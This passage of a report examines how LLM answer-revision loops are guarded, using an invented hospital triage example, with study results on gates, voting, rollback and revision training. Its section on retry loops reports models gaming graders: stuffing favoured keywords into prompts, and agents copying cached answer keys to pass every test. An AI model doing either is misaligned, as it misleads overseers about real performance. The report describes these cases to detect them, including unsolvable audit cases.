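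Simpler methods achieved much of the same benefit. With GPT-3.5, giving a hint before a single answer came within 0.6 points of the full method and took two model calls instead of about seven. Across five models and two mathematics tests, the full method beat a vote among eight answers by an average of only 1.5 points. The Llama models also received advice from GPT-3.5, a stronger model, so their gains don't show what a model can do by reviewing its own work.

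The stopping rule fails when two matching answers are wrong and GPT-3.5 accepts them. In the log about Mexican churches, such a rule could have ended the revision at D, three rounds before the model gave the right answer.

### Requiring a reason and excluding earlier answers

People often propose three further constraints: requiring a reason for any change, excluding earlier answers, and limiting a change to one step on the scale. None of the studies discussed here compared the same loop with and without any of these constraints, so the case for each rests on indirect evidence and arithmetic.

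Zhang's KEEP/CHANGE instruction for arithmetic allowed the model to change its answer only if it could identify a concrete contradiction. The model did not have to write the contradiction down, so nobody could check whether it had found one.

Models applied this condition very differently. Llama-3.1-8B chose CHANGE on 731 of 1,319 problems. Olmo-3.1-32B chose it on only 26, although about 690 of its answers were wrong. Frequent changes made sense for Llama, which started with more than 80% of its answers wrong, but the instruction may have preserved far more of Olmo's errors than it removed.

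A reader could check a written reason, but having to write one might not restrain the model much, since the models in *Who Flips?* readily argued for wrong options. A stricter rule would require an exact quotation from the nurse's note, which a reader or a program could check against the note. But this rule could also block good corrections. A model might rightly raise a patient's urgency because several mild signs are dangerous together, or because the note lacks a blood pressure reading, and no single quotation would prove either point.

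Forbidding a model's earlier answers stops it from repeating them, if it obeys, but also rules out the answers that were correct. If 80 of 100 first grades are right, a model that follows an instruction to give a different grade will get all 80 wrong. Even if it corrected the other 20, accuracy would fall to 20%.

Forbidding an answer makes sense when outside evidence has already shown that it is wrong. Tao and colleagues found that even then, a model often fails to find the right one. Naming the forbidden answer may also make the model more likely to copy it.

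### Limiting each change to one step

The table applies a one-step limit, which seems an obvious remedy for jumps, to the jump log (4, 4, 1, 5, 2). If the model proposes a grade more than one step away, the current grade moves one step in that direction. For simplicity, the proposed grades are the same with and without the limit, although in practice they would depend on the earlier grades in the model's prompt.

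| | First answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade without the limit | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Grade with the limit | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Error if 4 is correct, without → with the limit | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 2 → 1 |
| Error if 1 is correct, without → with the limit | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 0 → 2 | 4 → 3 | 1 → 2 |

If the first answer was right, the limit helps, because the grade stays within one step of the correct one and ends one grade off instead of two. But if the patient needed a 1, the limit does harm. Without it, the model reaches the correct grade in the second round and ends at 2, which is still urgent, whereas with the limit the patient never gets a grade more urgent than 3.

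Whether the limit is worthwhile depends on how often large changes are right and on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a model wants to move from 4 to 1, and the correct grade is 1 with probability q and otherwise 4. Let each grade of excess urgency cost 1 and each grade of insufficient urgency cost c. Accepting the jump has an expected cost of 3(1 − q). Moving only to 3 has an expected cost of 2cq + (1 − q). The limit is better when:

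2cq + (1 − q) < 3(1 − q), or q < 1 / (1 + c)

If blocking a correct jump is as harmful as allowing a wrong one, the limit is better when the jump has less than a 50% chance of being right. If wrongly leaving a patient waiting is ten times as harmful as wrongly treating one as urgent, the threshold falls to about 9%. A triage loop should therefore block jumps towards urgency only if they are almost always wrong, whereas a loop that marks essays could reasonably use a stricter limit.

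A one-step limit would not affect the repeat log or the drift log, because no change in either was larger than one grade. It can also make a jump look like drift. If the model proposes 1 in every round, the accepted grades are 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, which an analyst who sees only those grades would take for a gradual slide. The log should therefore store both the grade the model proposed and the grade the loop accepted.

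### A revision instruction for the urgency example

The instruction below allows any grade, so an urgent correction can take effect at once, but it calls for evidence and flags large changes.

| Line in the instruction | Basis |
|---|---|
| "Check this grade against the nurse's note. The grade may be right or wrong." | Indirect evidence: neutral wording lost the least accuracy in Zhang's comparison, but still lost some |
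| "Check that the reasons match the recorded vital signs, symptoms and medicines." | Partly supported: self-correction worked best on answers that were easy to verify, but Dewri's criteria improved explanations more than decisions |
| "Look for both overlooked danger and exaggerated danger." | A guess, based on the one-sided drift in Dewri's privacy questions |
| "List any errors you find. If there are none, write 'No errors'." | A guess: nobody has compared this wording with Freeman and colleagues' quota on grades |
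| "Keep the grade unless the note contradicts it." | Indirect evidence: Zhang's neutral instruction contained a similar condition |
| "If you change the grade, quote the part of the note that supports the change, or name the missing information." | A guess: it makes the reason easier to check |
| "You may give any grade from 1 to 5, including an earlier one." | Arithmetic: a ban or a one-step limit can block the correct grade |
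| "If the new grade differs by two or more, add 'Large change'." | A guess: it helps a person or a program find possible jumps |

The first prompt should also include the checks on vital signs, symptoms and medicines, so that any gains from describing the task more fully aren't attributed to the loop.

The lines have also not been tested together, and some that seem sensible separately may interfere with one another. An operator can replay saved first answers with the full instruction, then with one line removed at a time. The test set should include plenty of correct first grades as well as wrong ones. A line is worth keeping if removing it raises the harm rate or lowers the recovery rate by more than those rates vary between repeated runs of the same instruction.

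## Rules outside the model that decide which revision stands

A model may not always follow its revision instructions, so some guardrails leave the decision to a program outside the model. The program may decide in advance whether to ask for a revision, which can save a model call. Or it may accept or reject the revision after seeing it, which requires the extra call but lets the program compare the two answers.

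### Keeping the first answer by default

In the KEEP/CHANGE format that Zhang used for arithmetic, a rule outside the model determines which answer stands. The program switches to the new answer if the model's second reply contains a valid CHANGE. If the reply contains KEEP or fits neither form, the program normally keeps the first answer.

For OLMo-3-7B, where a third of the KEEPs were defaults, no answers flipped in either direction. All 786 wrong answers stayed wrong and accuracy remained at 40.4%, so skipping the second call would have given the same result.

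The same default prevented a large loss of accuracy for another model, Olmo-3.1-32B. If the program had used every new answer it could extract, accuracy would have fallen from 47.5% to 26.8%. With the rule, it rose to 48.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, which had far more errors to correct, the rule lowered accuracy by almost two points (43.0% instead of 44.8%). The figures come from slightly different sets of readable replies, and part of Olmo's drop to 26.8% probably comes from poor extraction rather than poor arithmetic.

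### Gates that decide before the revision

A gate tries to be more selective by predicting which answers a revision will improve. Zhang's procedure has five steps:

1. The model answers a set of questions with known answers and then revises every answer, which reveals the helpful and harmful flips.
2. A program records features of each first answer.
3. A classifier learns to predict the flips from those features.
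4. The program chooses a threshold from predictions on cases that the classifier didn't see while learning, and then freezes it.
5. For a new question, the program computes the same features and asks for a revision only if the prediction passes the threshold.

The features include the probabilities the model assigned to its words and to competing answers, the length of the reply, and whether the reply hit a limit. They also record whether the program found a readable final answer and whether the model assigned that answer the highest probability. The correct answer is available only during training.

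Finding likely errors isn't enough for a gate. A doubtful answer may stay wrong after revision, which wastes a call, and a confident one may be correct but easy to overturn. The results varied widely:

| Model and test | First answers | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Corr2Cause | 81.7% | 40.4% | 80.5% |
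| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

In the first row, the gate let through 276 helpful flips and 106 harmful ones, a net gain of 170 correct answers in 3,270. Always revising led to a net loss of about 278. If both sets of counts come from the same cases, the gate must have blocked at least 448 harmful flips.

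Nearly all of Llama-3.1-8B's improvement came from revision, and the gate added only 0.6 points. For the DeepSeek model, the gate apparently blocked 163 helpful flips while preventing 17 harmful ones. For Qwen3-Coder, the gate eliminated the entire gain from revision, although that gain may have come from a shift towards the more common answer rather than better reasoning.

Across all the models with a recorded gate, gating beat both simple policies far more often on BoolQ than elsewhere:

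| Test | Gate beat both policies | Median gain over first answers | Median share of revision tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 19 of 25 models | 0.5 points | 57% |
| GSM8K | 5 of 28 models | 0.1 points | 8% |
| Corr2Cause | 5 of 25 models | 0.3 points | 3% |

Revision lowered accuracy for most models on BoolQ, so a gate could do well there by rejecting many revisions. A threshold on a single confidence measure did almost as well on BoolQ, with a median gain of 0.4 points, though that median covers fewer models.

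Zhang also tried choosing one policy in advance for each combination of model and test: keep the first answers, always revise, or use the gate. In 10 of the 82 combinations, the chosen policy still did worse than the first answers.

Zhang calls all these outcomes exploratory. The surviving records don't link every result to a gate with frozen settings, or show that the training and test cases were separate. Some earlier versions of the program chose their thresholds on the validation data. This can inflate a gate's score, and even slight inflation could produce a median gain of half a point.

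### Pricing a harmful flip

Accuracy counts a harmful flip and a helpful one as equal and opposite, which may not match their consequences. Zhang gives a formula for the benefit of a gate compared with keeping every first answer:

benefit = P(accepted helpful flip) − λ × P(accepted harmful flip) − η × C

P is the share of all cases, and C is the average extra computation per case, counting unrevised cases as zero. λ is the number of helpful flips needed to offset one harmful flip, and η is the weight given to computation. Zhang tested only λ = 1 and η = 0, where the benefit equals the change in accuracy.

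Llama-3.1-70B's results on BoolQ, with 122 helpful and 159 harmful flips in 3,270 cases, make a useful test of the formula. Suppose a hypothetical gate blocks 60% of the harmful flips and 20% of the helpful ones. On average, it would produce these results:

| | Always revise | Hypothetical gate |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful flips accepted | 122 | 97.6 |
| Harmful flips accepted | 159 | 63.6 |
| Net change in correct answers | −37 | +34 |
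| Benefit with λ = 1 | −1.1 points | +1.0 point |
| Benefit with λ = 2 | −6.0 points | −0.9 points |
| Largest λ without a loss | 0.77 | 1.53 |

The gate turns a loss of about one point into a gain of about the same size. But if a harmful flip does twice as much harm as a helpful flip does good, keeping the first answers is better. Zhang's actual gate for this model reached 90.7%, up 1.4 points from the first answers. Given these counts, it must have blocked at least 83 of the 159 harmful flips to do that, even if it let every helpful flip through.

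The formula also gives a rule for a single case: revise if the predicted chance of a helpful flip exceeds the computation penalty plus λ times the predicted chance of a harmful flip. With a 12% chance of help, a 5% chance of harm and no computation penalty, the rule is to revise when λ is 1. When λ is 3, the weighted chance of harm is 15%, so the first answer stands.

A triage system needs different penalties for different errors, because missing an emergency does more harm than a false alarm. The formula also ignores changes from one wrong answer to another. If the correct grade is 1, changing a 5 to a 2 still leaves a wrong grade, but a much less dangerous one. An operator could instead assign a penalty to every pair of given and correct grades, then compare the average penalty with and without the gate.

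Training the gate takes many labelled cases. At the rates in this example, 1,000 graded notes would contain only about 37 helpful and 49 harmful flips. A classifier with dozens of features could easily overfit so few flips, so a confidence threshold would be a safer starting point.

### Voting over several revised answers

Voting doesn't require predicting which revisions will go wrong. For all four models that Bilal and colleagues tested, voting over eight separate chains of revision gave an average accuracy 4.5 to 12.5 points higher than an ordinary vote, but it took much more computation.

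Individual corrections often did not help, and for some models and rounds, harmful flips outnumbered helpful ones. The vote could still improve, because a harmful flip in one chain has no effect if enough other chains agree on the right answer.

For example, on a geometry problem with the answer 28°, five of the eight chains ended at 28° and the other three at 112°, 62° and 152°. The chain that ended at 112° had been correct in the second and third rounds, then went wrong in the fourth, when the critique missed the error. A loop with only that chain would have returned 112°, but the vote across all eight returned 28°.

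More rounds didn't reliably improve the vote. These are the accuracies for eight chains on a set of competition problems:

| Model | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25.0% | 27.5% | 32.5% | 27.5% |
| Ministral-8B | 45.0% | 35.0% | 42.5% | 40.0% |

Judging by the scores, the set seems to have only 40 questions, so the largest difference in the table is four questions. The scores are therefore weak evidence for any particular number of rounds.

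An operator could instead vote over the successive answers of one loop, which needs no extra calls. The vote would return 4 in the jump log (4, 4, 1, 5, 2), but would tie between 4 and 3 in the drift log (5, 4, 4, 3, 3). Successive answers also influence one another, so five of them provide less independent evidence than five separate chains.

For an ordered scale, the operator also has to choose between the most common grade and the median. If nine chains give four 1s, three 3s and two 4s, the most common grade is 1 and the median is 3. A split this wide is a good reason to ask a nurse, whichever rule the system uses.

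### Caps on rounds and stopping rules

A cap limits how often the model can change its answer, but it can't make harmful revision helpful. If the harm and recovery rates stay constant and add up to less than 100%, accuracy that starts above the break-even level falls every round, so the best cap is zero rounds. Accuracy that starts below that level rises every round, and a cap only saves computation.

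At the rates measured for Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic, one round of revision would give 54% of the eventual gain, two rounds 79% and three rounds 90%. Tao and colleagues also found almost no change after the first revision. A cap of one or two rounds could also prevent a loss where harmful flips become more common in later rounds, as Rahmani and colleagues reported for free text.

Other rules stop the loop when the answers show a certain pattern. The invented triage logs react differently to two of them:

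| Log | Grades | Stop when two grades in a row match | Stop when a grade returns after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 4, 4, 1, 5, 2 | Stops at 4 after round 1 | Doesn't stop |
| Repeat | 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 | Doesn't stop | Stops at 3 after round 2 |
| Drift | 5, 4, 4, 3, 3 | Stops at 4 after round 2 | Doesn't stop |

Grades can match by chance. For the patient in the earlier example, two fresh grades would match 46% of the time, and three would match 24% of the time. Requiring a third match makes an accidental stop less likely, but it adds a round and doesn't help when the model repeats the same mistake.

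When a model returns to an earlier answer, this is better evidence of indecision than of a settled answer. If the repeat log shows a grade going from 3 to 2 and back to 3, the model has given reasons for both grades, and the pattern favours neither. The program could pass both grades to a nurse instead of choosing the latest.

The model can also end the loop itself by reporting that it finds no errors. In the medical tests by Zhan and colleagues, most loops ended this way at the first review. Stopping early saves model calls, but the rule depends on the model's ability to detect its own mistakes.

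All of these rules also need a cap on the number of revisions, because none of them is certain to stop the loop. The operator must choose what to return when the loop reaches that cap. Operators usually return the last answer, but if the answers are still changing, returning the first answer or referring the question to a person is easier to defend.

### Deterministic checks and rollback

A deterministic check is a fixed test that gives the same result every time, such as whether a grade lies between 1 and 5. Rollback restores the last version that passed. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system that combines them. Its loops revise the prompts of agents that review contracts or software, so each "answer" is a new version of a prompt. A round works as follows:

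1. One model diagnoses why the current prompt failed on some training cases, and another drafts a small change.
2. A program checks the draft. It rejects a draft that makes too many edits, adds too many examples, tells the agent to read files or run commands, or breaks the required output format.
3. A third model grades the draft. It can reject a draft that passed the program's checks, but it can't rescue one that failed them.
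4. The program applies the draft, reruns the training cases and keeps the change only if the pass rate is at least as high as before.
5. After a failure, the drafting model receives the reason and tries again. If three attempts fail, the program restores the last good prompt.

Over about 50 rounds with ten sets of cases, Wahi recorded 13 rejections or reversals:

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
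| Draft told the agent to use files or commands | 3 |
| Draft added too many examples | 2 |
| Draft replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| Agent passed a test case that had no legitimate solution | 1 |

The grading model had approved all six changes that lowered the pass rate, including one that lowered it from 88.9% to 33.3%. It could assess the text of a draft but could not predict how an agent would behave with it, so the drops appeared only in the rerun.

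The total of 13 probably overstates what the automatic checks prevented. Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught the placeholder. The drafting model produced the two drafts with too many examples because its instructions allowed three, while the program allowed one. There was also no comparison with the same loops run without the checks.

Most of the sets had fewer than 20 cases, so one case could change the pass rate by more than five points. In the largest set, an optimisation run raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi treats this as the best evidence that the improvements carry over to new cases, but the held-out gain amounts to only two more passes.

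A triage loop could use the same mechanical checks. Suppose a hospital doesn't allow a grade of 4 or 5 for any patient with a systolic blood pressure below 90, and the patient in the jump log has a reading of 85. The first two grades, both 4, fail the check, and the 1 passes. The next grade, 5, fails, so the program restores the 1. The final grade, 2, passes and replaces it. The check rules out dangerous grades but gives no basis for choosing between 1 and 2. If no grade passes, the program has nothing to restore and should call a nurse.

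The rerun in step 4 cannot check a single patient's grade, because nobody yet knows the correct one, but the hospital can still use it to test changes to the triage prompt on old cases.

### When a retry loop learns to satisfy its grader

Every rejection gives the drafting model information about the grader. In Wahi's system, the drafting model keeps the whole conversation across its three attempts, including the grader's earlier objections. Wahi acknowledges that a draft accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may just match what the grader tends to accept.

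Retries make mistaken approvals more likely even if the model learns nothing from them. If a grader wrongly approves 10% of bad drafts, and each attempt is independent, at least one of three bad drafts will pass 27% of the time.

In one of Wahi's loops, the grader favoured certain keywords, so the optimising model changed the agent's prompt to put them in every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects stayed the same.

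The placeholder incident had a different cause. Without a scoring rubric, the model under revision returned text with no readable scores, and the program recorded each missing score as 3 out of 5. Because 3 was close to the average reference score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop accepted the broken prompt. As with OLMo's default KEEPs, the result came from a fallback in the program that wasn't visible in the summary score.

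Agents with file access found another shortcut by copying cached answer keys. They passed all 47 cases in one set of contract cases, compared with 68.1% on the same task without file access. Wahi discovered the copying because one case was faulty and no honest analysis could have passed it. The later system deliberately includes such cases, so that a perfect score triggers an audit. A hospital could similarly include ten blank notes with randomly chosen reference grades. A loop that matched all ten grades would almost certainly have had access to the key.

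Changing a grader's output format may work better than giving it more advice. Wahi found that four rewrites of a scoring rubric for software did not improve exact agreement with the reference scores. Asking for the reasons before the score raised agreement from 23 to 28 of the 54 items (42.6% to 51.9%). That is a small difference from a single run, and a model had produced most of the reference scores. A KEEP/CHANGE prompt could also ask for reasons before the verdict, but Wahi didn't test this on revisions of answers.

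### Training a model to revise

Instead of relying on outside rules, developers can train the model to make better revisions. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SCoRe, a method that does this with reinforcement learning, in which a model's answers receive numerical rewards and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored high.

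The researchers first tried fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, on pairs of wrong and corrected solutions. The model learned to fix errors in the recorded solutions but did worse on its own new ones, which contained different errors. When the researchers added examples of correct answers left unchanged, the model corrected too few answers. Accuracy was 55.0% in both passes, and no answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, much like OLMo's result.

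Ordinary reinforcement learning also tended to produce a model that wrote the best first answer it could and then hardly changed it. SCoRe uses two stages to prevent this:

1. The first stage rewards only the second answer. A penalty keeps the model's first answers close to those of the original model, so the reward has to come from better revisions.
2. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress. The bonus is α × (second reward − first reward), where α is a positive number, ideally above 1.

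Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and α is 2. In the second pass, correcting a wrong answer then earns 3, keeping a correct answer earns 1, and changing a correct answer to a wrong one loses 2.

Kumar and colleagues tested SCoRe with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 mathematics problems. The rates below convert their counts to the measures used for other loops:

| Training | First → second answer | Harm rate, h | Recovery rate, r | Break-even accuracy |
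|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% → 41.4% | 30.0% | 9.7% | 24% |
| Fine-tuning on corrections | 52.4% → 54.2% | 6.9% | 11.3% | 62% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% → 64.4% | 2.3% | 14.5% | 86% |

The largest change was in the harm rate. Training raised the initial accuracy below which revision could help from 24% to 86%. SCoRe's final answers were 11.8 points more accurate than the original model's first answers. Of that gain, 7.4 points came from better first answers and 4.4 from revision.

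Training Gemini 1.0 Pro with SCoRe increased its gain from revision on programming problems from 3.0 to 12.2 points. In the mathematics experiment, the gain fell from 4.4 to 2.6 points when Kumar and colleagues removed the progress bonus. This difference amounts to nine problems, so it is only modest evidence for the bonus.

The bonus could also teach the model to get its first answer wrong, if training credits that answer with the total reward for both answers. In the example with α = 2, the total is 3 for a wrong answer followed by a correction, but 2 for two correct answers. The results show little sign of this effect, since first-answer accuracy rose in mathematics and fell only slightly in programming, from 53.7% to 52.4%. *PAG*, a later method, avoids the problem by crediting each answer only with its own reward.

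*PAG* also trains the model to judge its first answer and revise only if it finds an error. It therefore puts a keep-or-change decision inside the model, with rewards for correct judgements as well as correct answers. The researchers compared it with their own version of SCoRe on 500 mathematics problems, averaging over 32 runs:

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B, first → final | Llama3-8B, first → final |
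|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% → 52.4% | 28.7% → 26.6% |
| One answer per problem | 61.6% → 62.4% | 32.4% → 32.4% |
| Two answers, no special stages | 62.1% → 64.0% | 33.3% → 35.4% |
| SCoRe, re-implemented | 61.9% → 63.9% | 32.0% → 35.2% |
| *PAG* | 62.2% → 65.2% | 35.1% → 36.7% |

SCoRe's two stages did no better here than plain training with two answers. The original program wasn't public, so the re-implementation may have missed something. *PAG* did best, but most of its improvement over the untrained models already appeared in the first answer.

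Other projects train the same skills in different orders. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) first fine-tunes a model on constructed examples of a wrong answer, a short explanation of the error and a correct answer, then uses reinforcement learning. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) alternates between training a model to solve problems and training it to judge its recent solutions. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) concludes from earlier work that reinforcement learning, rather than fine-tuning, makes self-correction usable, but adds that one trained system, ReVISE, revealed conditions in which refinement becomes unstable.

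The reward can also discourage useful revisions. In *Know When to Stop* (2026), a bonus for short responses lowered accuracy on competition mathematics because the model corrected fewer wrong intermediate answers. The paper's own method, which rewards parts of a response according to the answers the model reaches along the way, often preserved more of these corrections.

*ManimCode* (2026) trains a model to revise programs that draw educational animations. A near-copy of the original gets no reward, which discourages trivial edits. A revision that fails to run gets −1 if the original worked. The training includes only drafts that failed to run or that a review judged to need more work. In a triage loop without such a filter, giving no reward for an unchanged grade would push the model to change correct ones.

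Training also needs many cases with reliable answers. The small models in *PAG* were trained on 7,500 mathematics problems that a program could mark. A hospital would need experienced staff to grade each note. SCoRe's training covered only one round of revision, and Kumar and colleagues warn that later rounds may be less effective. An operator who wants four rounds from such a model would still have to measure the harm rate in each one.
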